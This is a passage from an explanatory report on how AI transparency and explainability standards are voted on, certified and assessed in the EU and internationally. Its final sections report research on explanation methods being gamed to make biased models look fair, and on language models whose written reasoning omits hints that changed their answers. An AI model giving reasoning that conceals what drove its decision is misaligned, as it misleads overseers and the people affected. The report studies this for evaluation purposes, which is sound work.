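SC 42 does not appear to have published its reasons for any of these changes. The March 2025 draft is a marked-up copy of an October 2024 text, and the markings suggest that the editors added "interpretability" between those dates to the title above the scope clause. The markings do not show who proposed the word or what the alternatives were.

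ISO and IEC published the specification in September 2025, ten months after the November 2024 due date given in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025).

### What counts as agreement

Standards bodies say they work by consensus, which does not require unanimity. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes. Consensus is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, reached by a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. A single company that dislikes a definition can't normally block it. Whether a trade union federation or a consumer group counts as an "important part" is a matter of judgement.

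In the European committees, the chair makes that judgement. Under the CEN-CENELEC rules (2026), the chair must try for unanimity, then for consensus, and assess whether any opposition is sustained. If the committee cannot agree, the national members can decide by majority, and the committee must record the opposition.

Formal votes on a finished draft have numerical thresholds. The ISO/IEC figures below come from the ISO/IEC Directives, as quoted in *dis rules*, a web page about a 2009 draft.

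| Body | Who votes | What approval requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, for an International Standard | National bodies | Two-thirds of the votes of the committee's participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | National bodies | At least 55 per cent of votes in favour, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all those voting |
| CENELEC | National bodies | More than half of votes in favour, and at least 71 per cent of weighted votes |
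| IEEE | Individuals, or companies in some projects | Usually 75 per cent of ballots returned, and 75 per cent of the votes in favour |

The second ISO/IEC condition, that no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative, is often the stricter one. Suppose 30 participating members vote on a draft standard, 20 for and 10 against. The draft has a two-thirds majority, but a third of the votes are negative, so it fails unless at least ten other national bodies also vote for it. If only the 30 vote, the draft needs 23 votes in favour.

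The CEN rule protects large countries. A draft approved by 25 of CEN's 34 members, with 74 per cent of the votes, would still fail if the nine members opposing it had 40 per cent of the population. ISO does not weight votes, so Luxembourg's vote on the definition of explainability in ISO/IEC 22989 counts as much as China's.

In an IEEE ballot on a standard such as IEEE 7001, people vote as individuals rather than on behalf of a country. An engineer can therefore vote directly on a definition of transparency, which isn't possible in ISO or CEN. But no national committee has to weigh the views of consumers, unions and companies before the vote. In a ballot group of 100 where 75 members return ballots and five of those abstain, 53 yes votes are enough to approve the draft.

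For standards that the European Commission has requested, including those for the AI Act, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* requires two counts, one of all members and one of "Blue-type" members, broadly the standards bodies of EU and EEA countries. If the Blue-type members approve a draft, it passes. If they reject a draft that the full membership supports, the technical boards discuss it, and the Blue-type vote is final if the boards can't agree. CEN and CENELEC introduced this rule to comply with a 2022 EU regulation. It prevents British or Turkish votes from deciding what is presumed to be transparent enough under European law.

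### Sharing a text between ISO and Europe

CEN and CENELEC have to look for suitable international work before they write their own standard. If no international text exists yet, they can offer the project to ISO or IEC and hold a European vote in parallel. The Vienna Agreement covers such work between CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement covers it between CENELEC and IEC.

Parallel approval gives companies one text to follow in Europe and elsewhere, as with ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy that SC 42 prepared with JTC 21. It also means that if Europeans want a stricter definition than the rest of SC 42 will accept, they have to compromise or write a separate European text, as they did on risk management.

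CEN and CENELEC review their own standards at least every five years, but they rely on ISO's review for the international standards they adopt. A fault in the European edition of ISO/IEC 22989 could therefore remain until SC 42 corrects it.

Once a European project begins, a "standstill" rule stops national standards bodies from publishing standards that could prejudice it, unless they obtain an exemption. If Germany's DIN thought JTC 21's definition of traceability was too weak, it could argue and vote against it, but it could not normally issue a stronger German standard on the same subject.

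### Who takes part in JTC 21

Counts of how many JTC 21 experts work for industry vary by source. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published one in January 2025. Of 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate group came from US companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society representatives made up 9 per cent of the members, or about 13 people.

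The committee's survey appears to contradict this. In March 2025, its task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be right if the survey counted consultants as independents. Moving the 24 consultants out of the industry group would leave the 54 company representatives with 38 per cent of the total and everyone else with 62 per cent. This is only a possible explanation, because the Commission does not define "independent" or give the number of replies. The uncertainty shows why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to declare their clients. A consultant paid by a bank and one paid by a consumer group may both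 be recorded as independent but could want very different definitions of an adequate explanation.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the membership list on the committee's online platform shows the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The survey results and the task group's proposals for making the process more inclusive are on the same platform, which requires a login.

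Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years, while a charity may send someone who has several other jobs. The European Commission acknowledges that long projects, the cost of taking part and a lack of standardisation skills make it hard for groups representing society to contribute. It gives them grants to help, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 a year to the trade union confederation ETUC, for standardisation in all fields, not just AI.

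Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It and ETUC also proposed the inclusiveness task group, which ETUC has led since the group began in January 2023. ANEC has experts in every working group and started a task force on AI and consumers in 2025. The environmental coalition ECOS seems only to monitor the work. These groups can comment and object, but only national bodies have formal votes, so the groups also need allies in the national committees.

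In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make the interpretive decisions needed to protect fundamental rights. Adding more charities to a committee would add expertise but would not give it a democratic mandate.

### The case for industry's role

The European Commission defends the strong presence of companies by saying that they have expertise and are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider.

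That is a good reason not to exclude people with interests, but they could still disclose those interests. An engineer at a credit-scoring company may know better than any other member whether a neural network can produce reliable reasons for each refusal of credit. The engineer's employer would also save money if the standard did not require those reasons. Other members could make better use of the engineer's advice if they knew both facts.

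The voting rules also limit companies' influence. Companies do not vote in CEN or CENELEC, so a draft that suited only them would still need the support of enough national bodies. How well this works depends on who sits on the national committees, and a company with offices in ten countries can send experts to ten of them. The Commission also notes in its reply that civil society groups believe patchy participation at national level harms their influence in Europe.

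### Publishing first and correcting later

A European draft normally goes through two votes. The first is held alongside a 12-week public enquiry, during which anyone can comment through a national body. The committee must then decide what to do about each comment. The second, the Formal Vote on the final text, lasts eight weeks. Under the ordinary rules, the committee may skip the second vote if the first is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes.

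In October 2025, with the standards for the AI Act already late, the technical boards of CEN-CENELEC approved exceptional measures to speed them up. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could make final comments on each draft before the enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive and the committee skipped the Formal Vote, it would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard and start preparing that version straight after publication.

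The boards cited urgent demand and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They said they had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers and other interests. There is a serious case for speed, since a supplier without a standard has to work out the Act's requirements alone. An imperfect standard might serve the supplier and its customers better than none.

The shortcut mostly disadvantages people outside the committee, because the enquiry is their main chance to be heard. Under the ordinary rules, the committee could accept a good comment, correct the draft and hold the Formal Vote. With the shortcut, it would have to leave the correction for the next edition. For instance, if the committee used the shortcut for the draft on logging, and a consumer group objected during the enquiry to the draft's circular definition of traceability, the standard would still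 be published with that definition. The Commission could then cite the standard in the Official Journal, which would give the flawed text legal effect.

Skipping the Formal Vote saves the eight weeks set by the CEN-CENELEC rules, plus the time needed to prepare a final text. That is modest beside delays of a year or more. The package has not met its target either, because the logging standard is not due until May 2027 and the transparency standard is further behind. Most of the benefit probably has to come from the small drafting group. The committee could keep the Formal Vote for definitions and thresholds that affect people's rights with fairly little delay.

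### Who may read the standards

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free access to several harmonised standards. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones requested.

The European Commission accepts this duty only for standards already cited in the Official Journal. On that view, anyone can now request EN 18286, but the duty does not cover JTC 21's drafts on transparency and human oversight. People therefore have a right to the text only once it is too late to change it, although they can still comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

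The ruling does not cover most of the documents that contain the definitions. TS 6254, for example, is not a harmonised standard, and ISO charges 204 Swiss francs for it (ISO, 2025). The free preview includes the definitions, but Ines would have to pay to read the full guidance on explanations like the one her lender must give her.

### The complaint about names and minutes

Working papers are harder to obtain than finished standards. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents "should not" leave the organisations involved in the work. In their code of conduct, CEN and CENELEC also ask participants not to reveal who said what in a meeting or whom the speaker works for, unless the official minutes include this information or the speaker agrees.

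Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. In August, the Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations. It later explained that five officials in the responsible unit could log in to the committee's folders, but that CEN-CENELEC held the documents.

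By then the organisation had already complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to make experts' affiliations public, ensure that consultants disclosed their clients, and further improve the balance of interests in standard-setting. It also called for public access to the committees' minutes and working documents.

The Commission argued that disclosing preparatory material would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. This is plausible for drafts, since fewer people might buy a standard if a nearly identical draft were free. It is much less convincing for a list of the experts' employers, which can't substitute for the standard. A better argument for keeping individual remarks private is that experts may be more willing to concede a point if their employers won't read about it. Minutes could record the arguments without the names, which would be enough to explain why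 a definition changed.

The Commission also revised its account of its own role. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was "not responsible for the content" of standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that quotation was incomplete and accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after drafting. But it still said that the technical content belonged to the standards bodies.

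The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with transparency. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards. It had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

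In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. Her summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, a meaningful review of finished standards and efforts to involve civil society. She also encourages the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and makes a series of suggestions. She announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

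The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, but it could act on them through its requests for standards. Its request for the AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small companies and societal groups take part. In a future request, the Commission could also ask for published agendas, summaries of the main disagreements and a breakdown of experts by employer and funder.

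### The proposed new regulation

A more lasting change would need legislation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new Regulation on European Standardisation to replace the 2012 regulation, and that OpenForum Europe, an interest group for openness in computing, welcomed the proposal on 7 October 2026. The 2012 regulation contains the current rules on the Commission's requests, the participation of societal groups, public information about standards work and formal objections to cited standards, so replacing it opens all of these rules to revision.

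The proposal came out before the Ombudsman's decision, but the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text and could add requirements on minutes and affiliations. They are unlikely to finish in time to affect the transparency standard that suppliers need by December 2027. A new law could affect later editions more, including those in which JTC 21 has promised to address the comments it postponed.

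## How conformity is assessed and what a certificate covers

An assessor can certify one of a company's products, one of its employees, or the way it runs its AI work. A buyer who sees only "AI certified" in a brochure cannot tell which of these the certificate covers.

| Examined | Example | What the certificate claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's processes meet the standard | How any particular model behaves |
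| Product | IEEE CertifAIEd mark | The product met the scheme's criteria for a stated use | Other uses, later versions and anything the criteria omit |
| Person | Certificate for an auditor or AI ethicist | The person met requirements for knowledge or experience | Whether an employer follows the person's advice |

Certificates for people cause the most obvious confusion. A consultant who advertises as an "ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor" has usually completed a course and passed an exam. The consultant's firm may have no certified management system, and the title is not evidence about any AI product the firm sells.

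Product certification is the least developed type. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed two documents on assessing the conformity of AI systems as under development: ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing certification schemes, and prEN 18285, JTC 21's framework. A buyer is therefore more likely to see a certificate for a management system than one for a product.

### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

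Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor of the software that scored Mara's job application would start by setting the *scope* of its management system, which might include "development and support of recruitment software" but not the vendor's research laboratory. The certificate states the scope, and a buyer should read that first because the vendor may have left out the product it is selling.

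The vendor then assesses its *risks*, using its own criteria for what is acceptable. It might record that recruiters cannot see why an applicant scored low, and rate that risk as moderate.

A separate *impact assessment* covers the possible consequences for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. Mara's interests enter the process here, which partly addresses the Commission's complaint that ISO's management standards frame risk from the organisation's perspective. The vendor must consider the results in its risk assessment, but it still decides what to do about them.

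The vendor then selects *controls*, the measures that keep risks within the chosen limits. An annex lists 38 controls for reference. The vendor compares its own controls with the list and records in a "statement of applicability" which ones it uses and why it has excluded the rest.

The vendor must also carry out *internal audits*, using people who do not audit their own work, and its top management must review the results. An outside certifier then audits the system in two stages. In the first, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the vendor is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the processes. The vendor must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate.

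A certificate normally lasts three years, with a *surveillance visit* at least once a year. Each visit covers only part of the management system. A vendor that retrains its model every month could release 12 versions between visits, and the auditors might look at the release records for two of them.

### The controls on information

Four of the 38 controls concern information for users and other interested parties. Under three of them, the vendor has to work out what information users need and provide it, give people outside the company a way to report harmful effects, and plan how it will tell users about incidents. Only the fourth deals with what the vendor should tell somebody like Mara, and it is weak. It requires the vendor to determine and document its *obligations* to report information to interested parties. If the vendor concludes that it has none because the retailer deals with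 applicants, a short note explaining this could be enough.

None of the four requires reasons for individual decisions, so the vendor could pass its audit even though neither it nor the retailer can explain Mara's score of 41. The vendor would record the risk that nobody can explain a low score, accept that risk as long as a recruiter reviews each rejection, and write a manual explaining that higher scores indicate a better match. The internal auditors would confirm that the manual exists and that staff update it with each release. The external auditors would find that the vendor did what it had planned, and the certifier would issue the certificate.

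The certificate still has some value in such a case, because the vendor has had to write down that the scores are unexplained, make somebody responsible for the risk and open a channel for complaints, which gives a buyer something to challenge. Another annex to ISO/IEC 42001 suggests transparency and explainability as an objective an organisation might adopt. If the vendor had adopted the objective "recruiters can obtain the reasons for every score", auditors would have expected it to pursue and measure that objective. A vendor can reduce what it has to prove by adopting weaker objectives, so a buyer learns more from the statement of applicability and the impact assessment than from the certificate.

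### Rules for the certifiers

Certifiers must also meet standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, including impartiality rules such as a ban on advising a company on building its management system and then certifying the result. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. These mainly concern auditors' competence, since an auditor experienced in checking factories may not know what to ask about training data.

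When ISO/IEC 42006 was published, ISO/IEC 42001 had been on sale for about 19 months, and certifiers had already issued certificates under the general rules. A buyer can ask whether the certifier holds accreditation that covers ISO/IEC 42006. Better auditors might notice that a vendor's impact assessment ignores unexplained rejections, but they still audit against ISO/IEC 42001, which does not require the vendor to explain them.

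### The European quality standard

EN 18286, the standard JTC 21 wrote for the AI Act, uses a different idea of quality. According to the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), quality can be understood as "compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the Act places on providers. The hiring vendor could decide under ISO/IEC 42001 that uninterpretable scores were an acceptable risk, but under the European draft it would have to show how it meets Article 13, which requires that deployers be able to interpret the output.

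The draft has clauses on a strategy for regulatory compliance, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, all of which Article 17 of the Act requires. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes the draft as turning that article into controls that organisations can implement and audit. A company does not need a second management system to use the draft. It suggests that makers of medical devices, for example, add its requirements to their existing quality system, and one annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

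Sources date the standard between June and October 2026 because they refer to different events. The approval vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC announced on 30 July that it had been published. The European Parliament gives October as the publication date, which fits the standard's citation in the Official Journal rather than the release of its text. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 made that citation, which took effect on 14 October.

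The presumption of conformity began only with the citation in October. On 23 July, the British standards body was already advertising the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", in BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). The claim was nearly 12 weeks early, and it was too broad even after October because the standard covers quality management, not the requirements for the product.

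The presumption applies to any provider that meets the standard, with or without a certificate from an outside body. A certificate may still be useful evidence if an authority later doubts that the provider meets the standard.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

Article 43 of the Act determines who checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale. The table is based on the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*.

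| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment | The provider |
| Biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if those standards and specifications are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
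| AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires |

When a biometric system for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution needs a notified body's assessment, a market surveillance authority acts as that body.

Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own quality management system against Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the product requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. The systems that refused Ines and rejected Mara would both take this route. A CE marking on either would mean that the provider had done the assessment itself, and Article 43 does not require it to involve anyone else.

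Under the other route, a *notified body* assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence and, if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, run its own. In some circumstances it can examine the trained model. These powers also apply to AI in the Annex I products.

With no transparency standard cited, a supplier of facial recognition loses the option of assessing itself and must go to a notified body, while a supplier of credit scoring still assesses itself, with no standard to guide it. A recital of the Act justifies the limited role of outside assessors on the grounds that their experience is in product safety and AI involves different kinds of risk. That is a fair reason to introduce outside assessment slowly, but a less convincing reason to let credit-scoring suppliers assess themselves even where their own staff have no more experience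 of fundamental rights than the assessors.

Under the 2026 amendments, including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself make an outside assessment necessary if the product law does not require one. But a manufacturer that avoids an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards must now also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's product requirements, and most of those standards do not exist yet. Any system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

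### Notified bodies

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Notification* that a national authority must verify a company and report its designation to the Commission and the other member states before the company can act as a notified body. Accreditation to certify management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a firm the right to assess products under the Act.

Article 35 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to give each notified body an identification number and keep a public list of these bodies. The total changes with every designation, so the list is the only dependable count. A provider offered an "AI Act certificate" can look up the issuing body there. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act reported that designation has been slow.

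Bodies that already assess medical devices or other Annex I products can assess the AI in them if an authority has checked their independence and competence against parts of the Act. They must apply for designation under the Act itself by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products take effect.

### How a CertifAIEd assessment runs

IEEE's CertifAIEd programme is voluntary and examines a particular product in a particular setting. The company starts by describing the product, what it is for and whom it affects. This description determines which criteria apply. The programme has separate sets of criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, so a buyer interested in explanations should check that the assessment included transparency.

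The company then collects evidence for each criterion and an assessor scores it. If the hiring software's vendor had to show that users can challenge decisions effectively, a written appeals policy would be weak evidence, while a record showing that recruiters had reviewed 200 contested scores and changed 30 would be much stronger. A certifier who did not carry out the assessment reviews the case before IEEE grants the mark.

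A CertifAIEd assessment addresses Mara's problem more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, because the assessor looks at the product and at what people can do about its decisions. But the mark has no legal effect under the AI Act. The programme also certifies individuals, so "we are CertifAIEd" might mean only that one employee has qualified as an assessor.

### Claims about TS 6254

A supplier cannot validly claim to be "certified to ISO/IEC TS 6254", because the document sets no required level of explainability. Two suppliers could both follow it carefully, with one giving applicants a full account of their scores and the other giving them a one-sentence justification unrelated to the decision.

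A certifier could write its own scheme using the vocabulary of TS 6254 and add pass marks. The certificate would then show conformity to that scheme, so a buyer would need to read the scheme. A supplier without such a certificate can still make a modest, accurate claim, such as "we used TS 6254 to choose our explanations for loan officers, and here are our reasons".

### One question, three kinds of evidence

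Suppose an assessor has to decide whether the deployer can interpret the output of the software that refused Ines. Because the software scores credit, the assessor would probably be an employee of the supplier or a consultant it hired, and might be reluctant to delay a launch.

The assessor begins with the documents. The instructions for use should explain what a score means, how often borrowers with each score default, and when a score is likely to mislead. The assessor checks that they describe the version on sale and looks for evidence that the supplier found out what loan officers need to know. In this case the instructions are accurate, and they mention on page 60 that the software counts a missing address history as zero years.

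The interviews come next. A guide to internal assessments from Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, recommends speaking to a technical expert about design and testing, to the business owner about purpose and oversight, and to operators about when and how they can override the system. In this case, the engineer describes the missing-data rule correctly, but the head of lending has never heard of it. One loan officer correctly explains a score of 1 as "a one-in-five chance of default", while another mistakes it for "the bottom 1 per cent".

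Interviews show what people say they understand, so the assessor also runs a test. Ten loan officers each get the instructions, the usual training and the same eight applications, and have to state what each score tells them and whether they would rely on it. In one application, the applicant earns €40,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for four years, but the address history is missing. The software calculates

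4 − (2 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 2

and recommends refusal. With the correct history the score would be 4, well above the pass mark of 3. The screen shows "address history: none", and nine of the ten officers accept the refusal.

On the other seven applications, the officers give 63 correct answers out of 70, or 90 per cent. Overall they get 64 out of 80 right, or 80 per cent. The Act does not specify whether either figure is good enough. The assessor might pass the system on the average, or give more weight to the fault that misled nearly everyone. If 2 per cent of the lender's 5,000 yearly applications lack an address history, the fault could affect up to 100 people a year.

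The assessor has to make other choices that no document settles. One is who takes the test, since ten experienced officers picked by the supplier might do better than ten new recruits. The supplier could also blame the lender for not training its staff, because the Act requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight. The lender could reply that a warning on page 60 is not "clear". The assessor must also choose between the narrow and broad readings of "interpret". On the broad reading, the officers should also have had to explain why Ines scored 1, and a supplier with a neural network might fail that part altogether.

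Standard Intelligence's guide allows three conclusions: conformity demonstrated, demonstrated subject to remediation, or not demonstrated. The second seems right here, on condition that the supplier changes the software to give no score until someone enters the address history. Another assessor could reasonably insist on repeating the test before accepting the fix.

The same supplier could satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor on the same question more easily. It has a process for deciding what users need to know, the manual follows from that process, and the manual includes the missing-data rule. Unless the supplier had committed to testing users' understanding, the auditor would have little basis for asking ten loan officers to read eight scores.

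## Whether explanations are accurate and help people catch errors

An explanation can help a loan officer catch a wrong refusal only if it accurately describes how the software reached its decision and the officer can use it. Accuracy and usefulness need separate tests, because an explanation can be accurate but too long for anyone to read, or clear but false.

### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

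Evaluators can measure behavioural accuracy, as TS 6254 defines it, by counting how often an explanation predicts the system's decisions. Suppose the rule "refuse after two missed payments" is meant to explain a lender's model. If the rule gives the same result as the model for 92 of 100 test applicants, it scores 92 per cent.

But "approve everybody" would score 80 per cent on the same applicants, so a fairer measure is how much of the remaining gap the rule closes:

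(92 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 60 per cent

The average also doesn't show who gets a false explanation. Suppose that five of the eight mismatches are people the model refused although they had missed fewer than two payments. Only the 20 refused applicants receive a letter with reasons, and the supplier could truthfully report 92 per cent agreement even though the rule predicts approval for a quarter of them.

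A supplier could also pass or fail a 90 per cent threshold by chance. If the 100 applicants are a random sample, a score of 92 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 85 to 96 per cent. With 2,000 applicants, the range narrows to roughly 91 to 93 per cent.

A high score also does not show that missed payments caused the refusals, because applicants who missed payments may also have low incomes and be refused for that reason. To find out, a tester has to change only the missed payments in an application and run the model again.

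### Post-hoc methods that contradict each other

Post-hoc methods are meant to identify what influenced a decision, but they often give different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a bankruptcy counting towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

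The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods included LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and a version of SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs. On a neural network that predicted the risk scores of US defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods agreed less on news articles, where each word is a factor, but LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions of an image mattered. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses they relied on an arbitrary preference, such as a favourite method, or gave no way to choose.

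Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they can address different questions. They do so even when applied to the simple formula used to refuse Ines. One unit of income in that formula is €10,000.

| Factor | Effect of one more unit | Contribution compared with zero | Contribution compared with the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€40,000) | +1 | +4 | 0 |
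| Missed payments (2) | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| Years at address (2) | +0.5 | +1 | −1 |

The columns show results from three common methods, and all the figures are correct. Her two years at the address count in her favour in one column, which compares them with none, and against her in the next, which compares them with the average of four. A letter that gives points without stating the comparison is therefore ambiguous, and a supplier that chooses its method after seeing the results can choose which reasons to give.

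Suppliers can also deliberately make these methods give misleading explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that LIME and SHAP are open to attack and to "fair washing", which makes a biased model look fair. Both methods run the model on altered data, and many of the altered applications don't describe a realistic person. A dishonest supplier could program its software to detect these applications and score them by a harmless rule, while still penalising real applicants for where they live.

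Newer results on language models are mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's results for 116 features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity, with the effects of altering those features directly. SHAP's importance estimates had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation for the direction of the effect. Such an explanation might help a developer decide which features to examine, but an applicant needs to know whether a factor helped or hurt.

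### Measures that contradict each other

A standard could require explanations to be *faithful*, meaning true to how the model behaves for a particular input. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They compare three measures:

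- *Sufficiency* is how far the score falls when the model sees only the factors named in the explanation. A small fall is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when the model sees everything except those factors. A large fall is better.
- *Infidelity* is the average of (predicted change − actual change)² over many small alterations to the input. A low value is better.

For example, a neural network might refuse an applicant with missed payments, an old default and a new address. The table gives the network's refusal score, from 0 to 1, for different parts of the applicant's file.

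| What the network sees | Score for refusal |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Missed payments only | 0.60 |
| New address only | 0.30 |
| Everything except missed payments | 0.85 |
| Everything except the new address | 0.60 |

If the refusal letter may name only one factor, the missed payments rank higher on sufficiency, because keeping only them lowers the score by 0.30, compared with 0.60 for keeping only the new address. The new address ranks higher on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.30. Removing the missed payments lowers it by only 0.05, since the old default carries much the same information. Both measures describe the network correctly, and a supplier could report whichever one supports the factor named in its letters.

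Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because someone still has to decide what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test that claim, and how to combine the results. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. One US bank has proposed choosing the reasons by their average contribution in a version of SHAP. The form and purpose of the notices justify some choices in that procedure but leave others open.

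Some checks are too easy to show much about whether an explanation is accurate. Many methods divide a score into parts that add up to the total, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these methods trivially pass a test of whether they do so. If Ines's lender swapped her two figures and told her that she had lost 1 point for missed payments and 3 for her address, the explanation would be wrong, but the figures would still add up to 4.

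### Reasoning written by language models

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a lender using one might want to send that text to applicants it turns down. Researchers usually test whether such reasoning is accurate by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the text mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from a stolen answer key. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, a separate language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

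The models switched in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and larger models were not consistently better. It was 79.4 per cent for the stolen-key hint, 53.9 per cent for the professor hint and 35.5 per cent for the hint about a supposed earlier answer. This pattern is a concern for lending, where the hint might be a branch manager's written comment that she expects a refusal.

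People who see only the final answer learn less than those who also see the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Keyword searches miss paraphrases and can count unrelated uses of a word like "source". But the gap is large enough that assessors should test the text applicants will receive as well as the reasoning engineers can read.

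The result also depends on which method is used to judge the explanations. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three automatic checks to the same 10,276 cases and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. If a standard set a pass mark of 90 per cent, six of the 12 models would pass under the most lenient check and none under the strictest.

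Earlier tests gave lower rates. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that GPT-4o acknowledged hints in 5 to 16 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2 Flash in 22 to 56 per cent. The earlier and later tests used different questions, hints and checks, so the difference in rates does not measure how much models have improved.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention a hint while checking an answer it reached without it. A tester who only looks for the professor's name would misclassify both cases, which is a reason not to rely on hint tests at all.

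Whether such text is a rationale in the ISO/IEC sense therefore varies from case to case. Reasoning that correctly attributes the answer to the professor is a rationale, while an argument from chemistry that had no effect on the answer is at best a justification. If both affected the answer, the text might mention only the chemistry and still count as a rationale. A standard that required only a rationale could therefore be met without disclosing the branch manager's note.

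### Predicting what a language model will do

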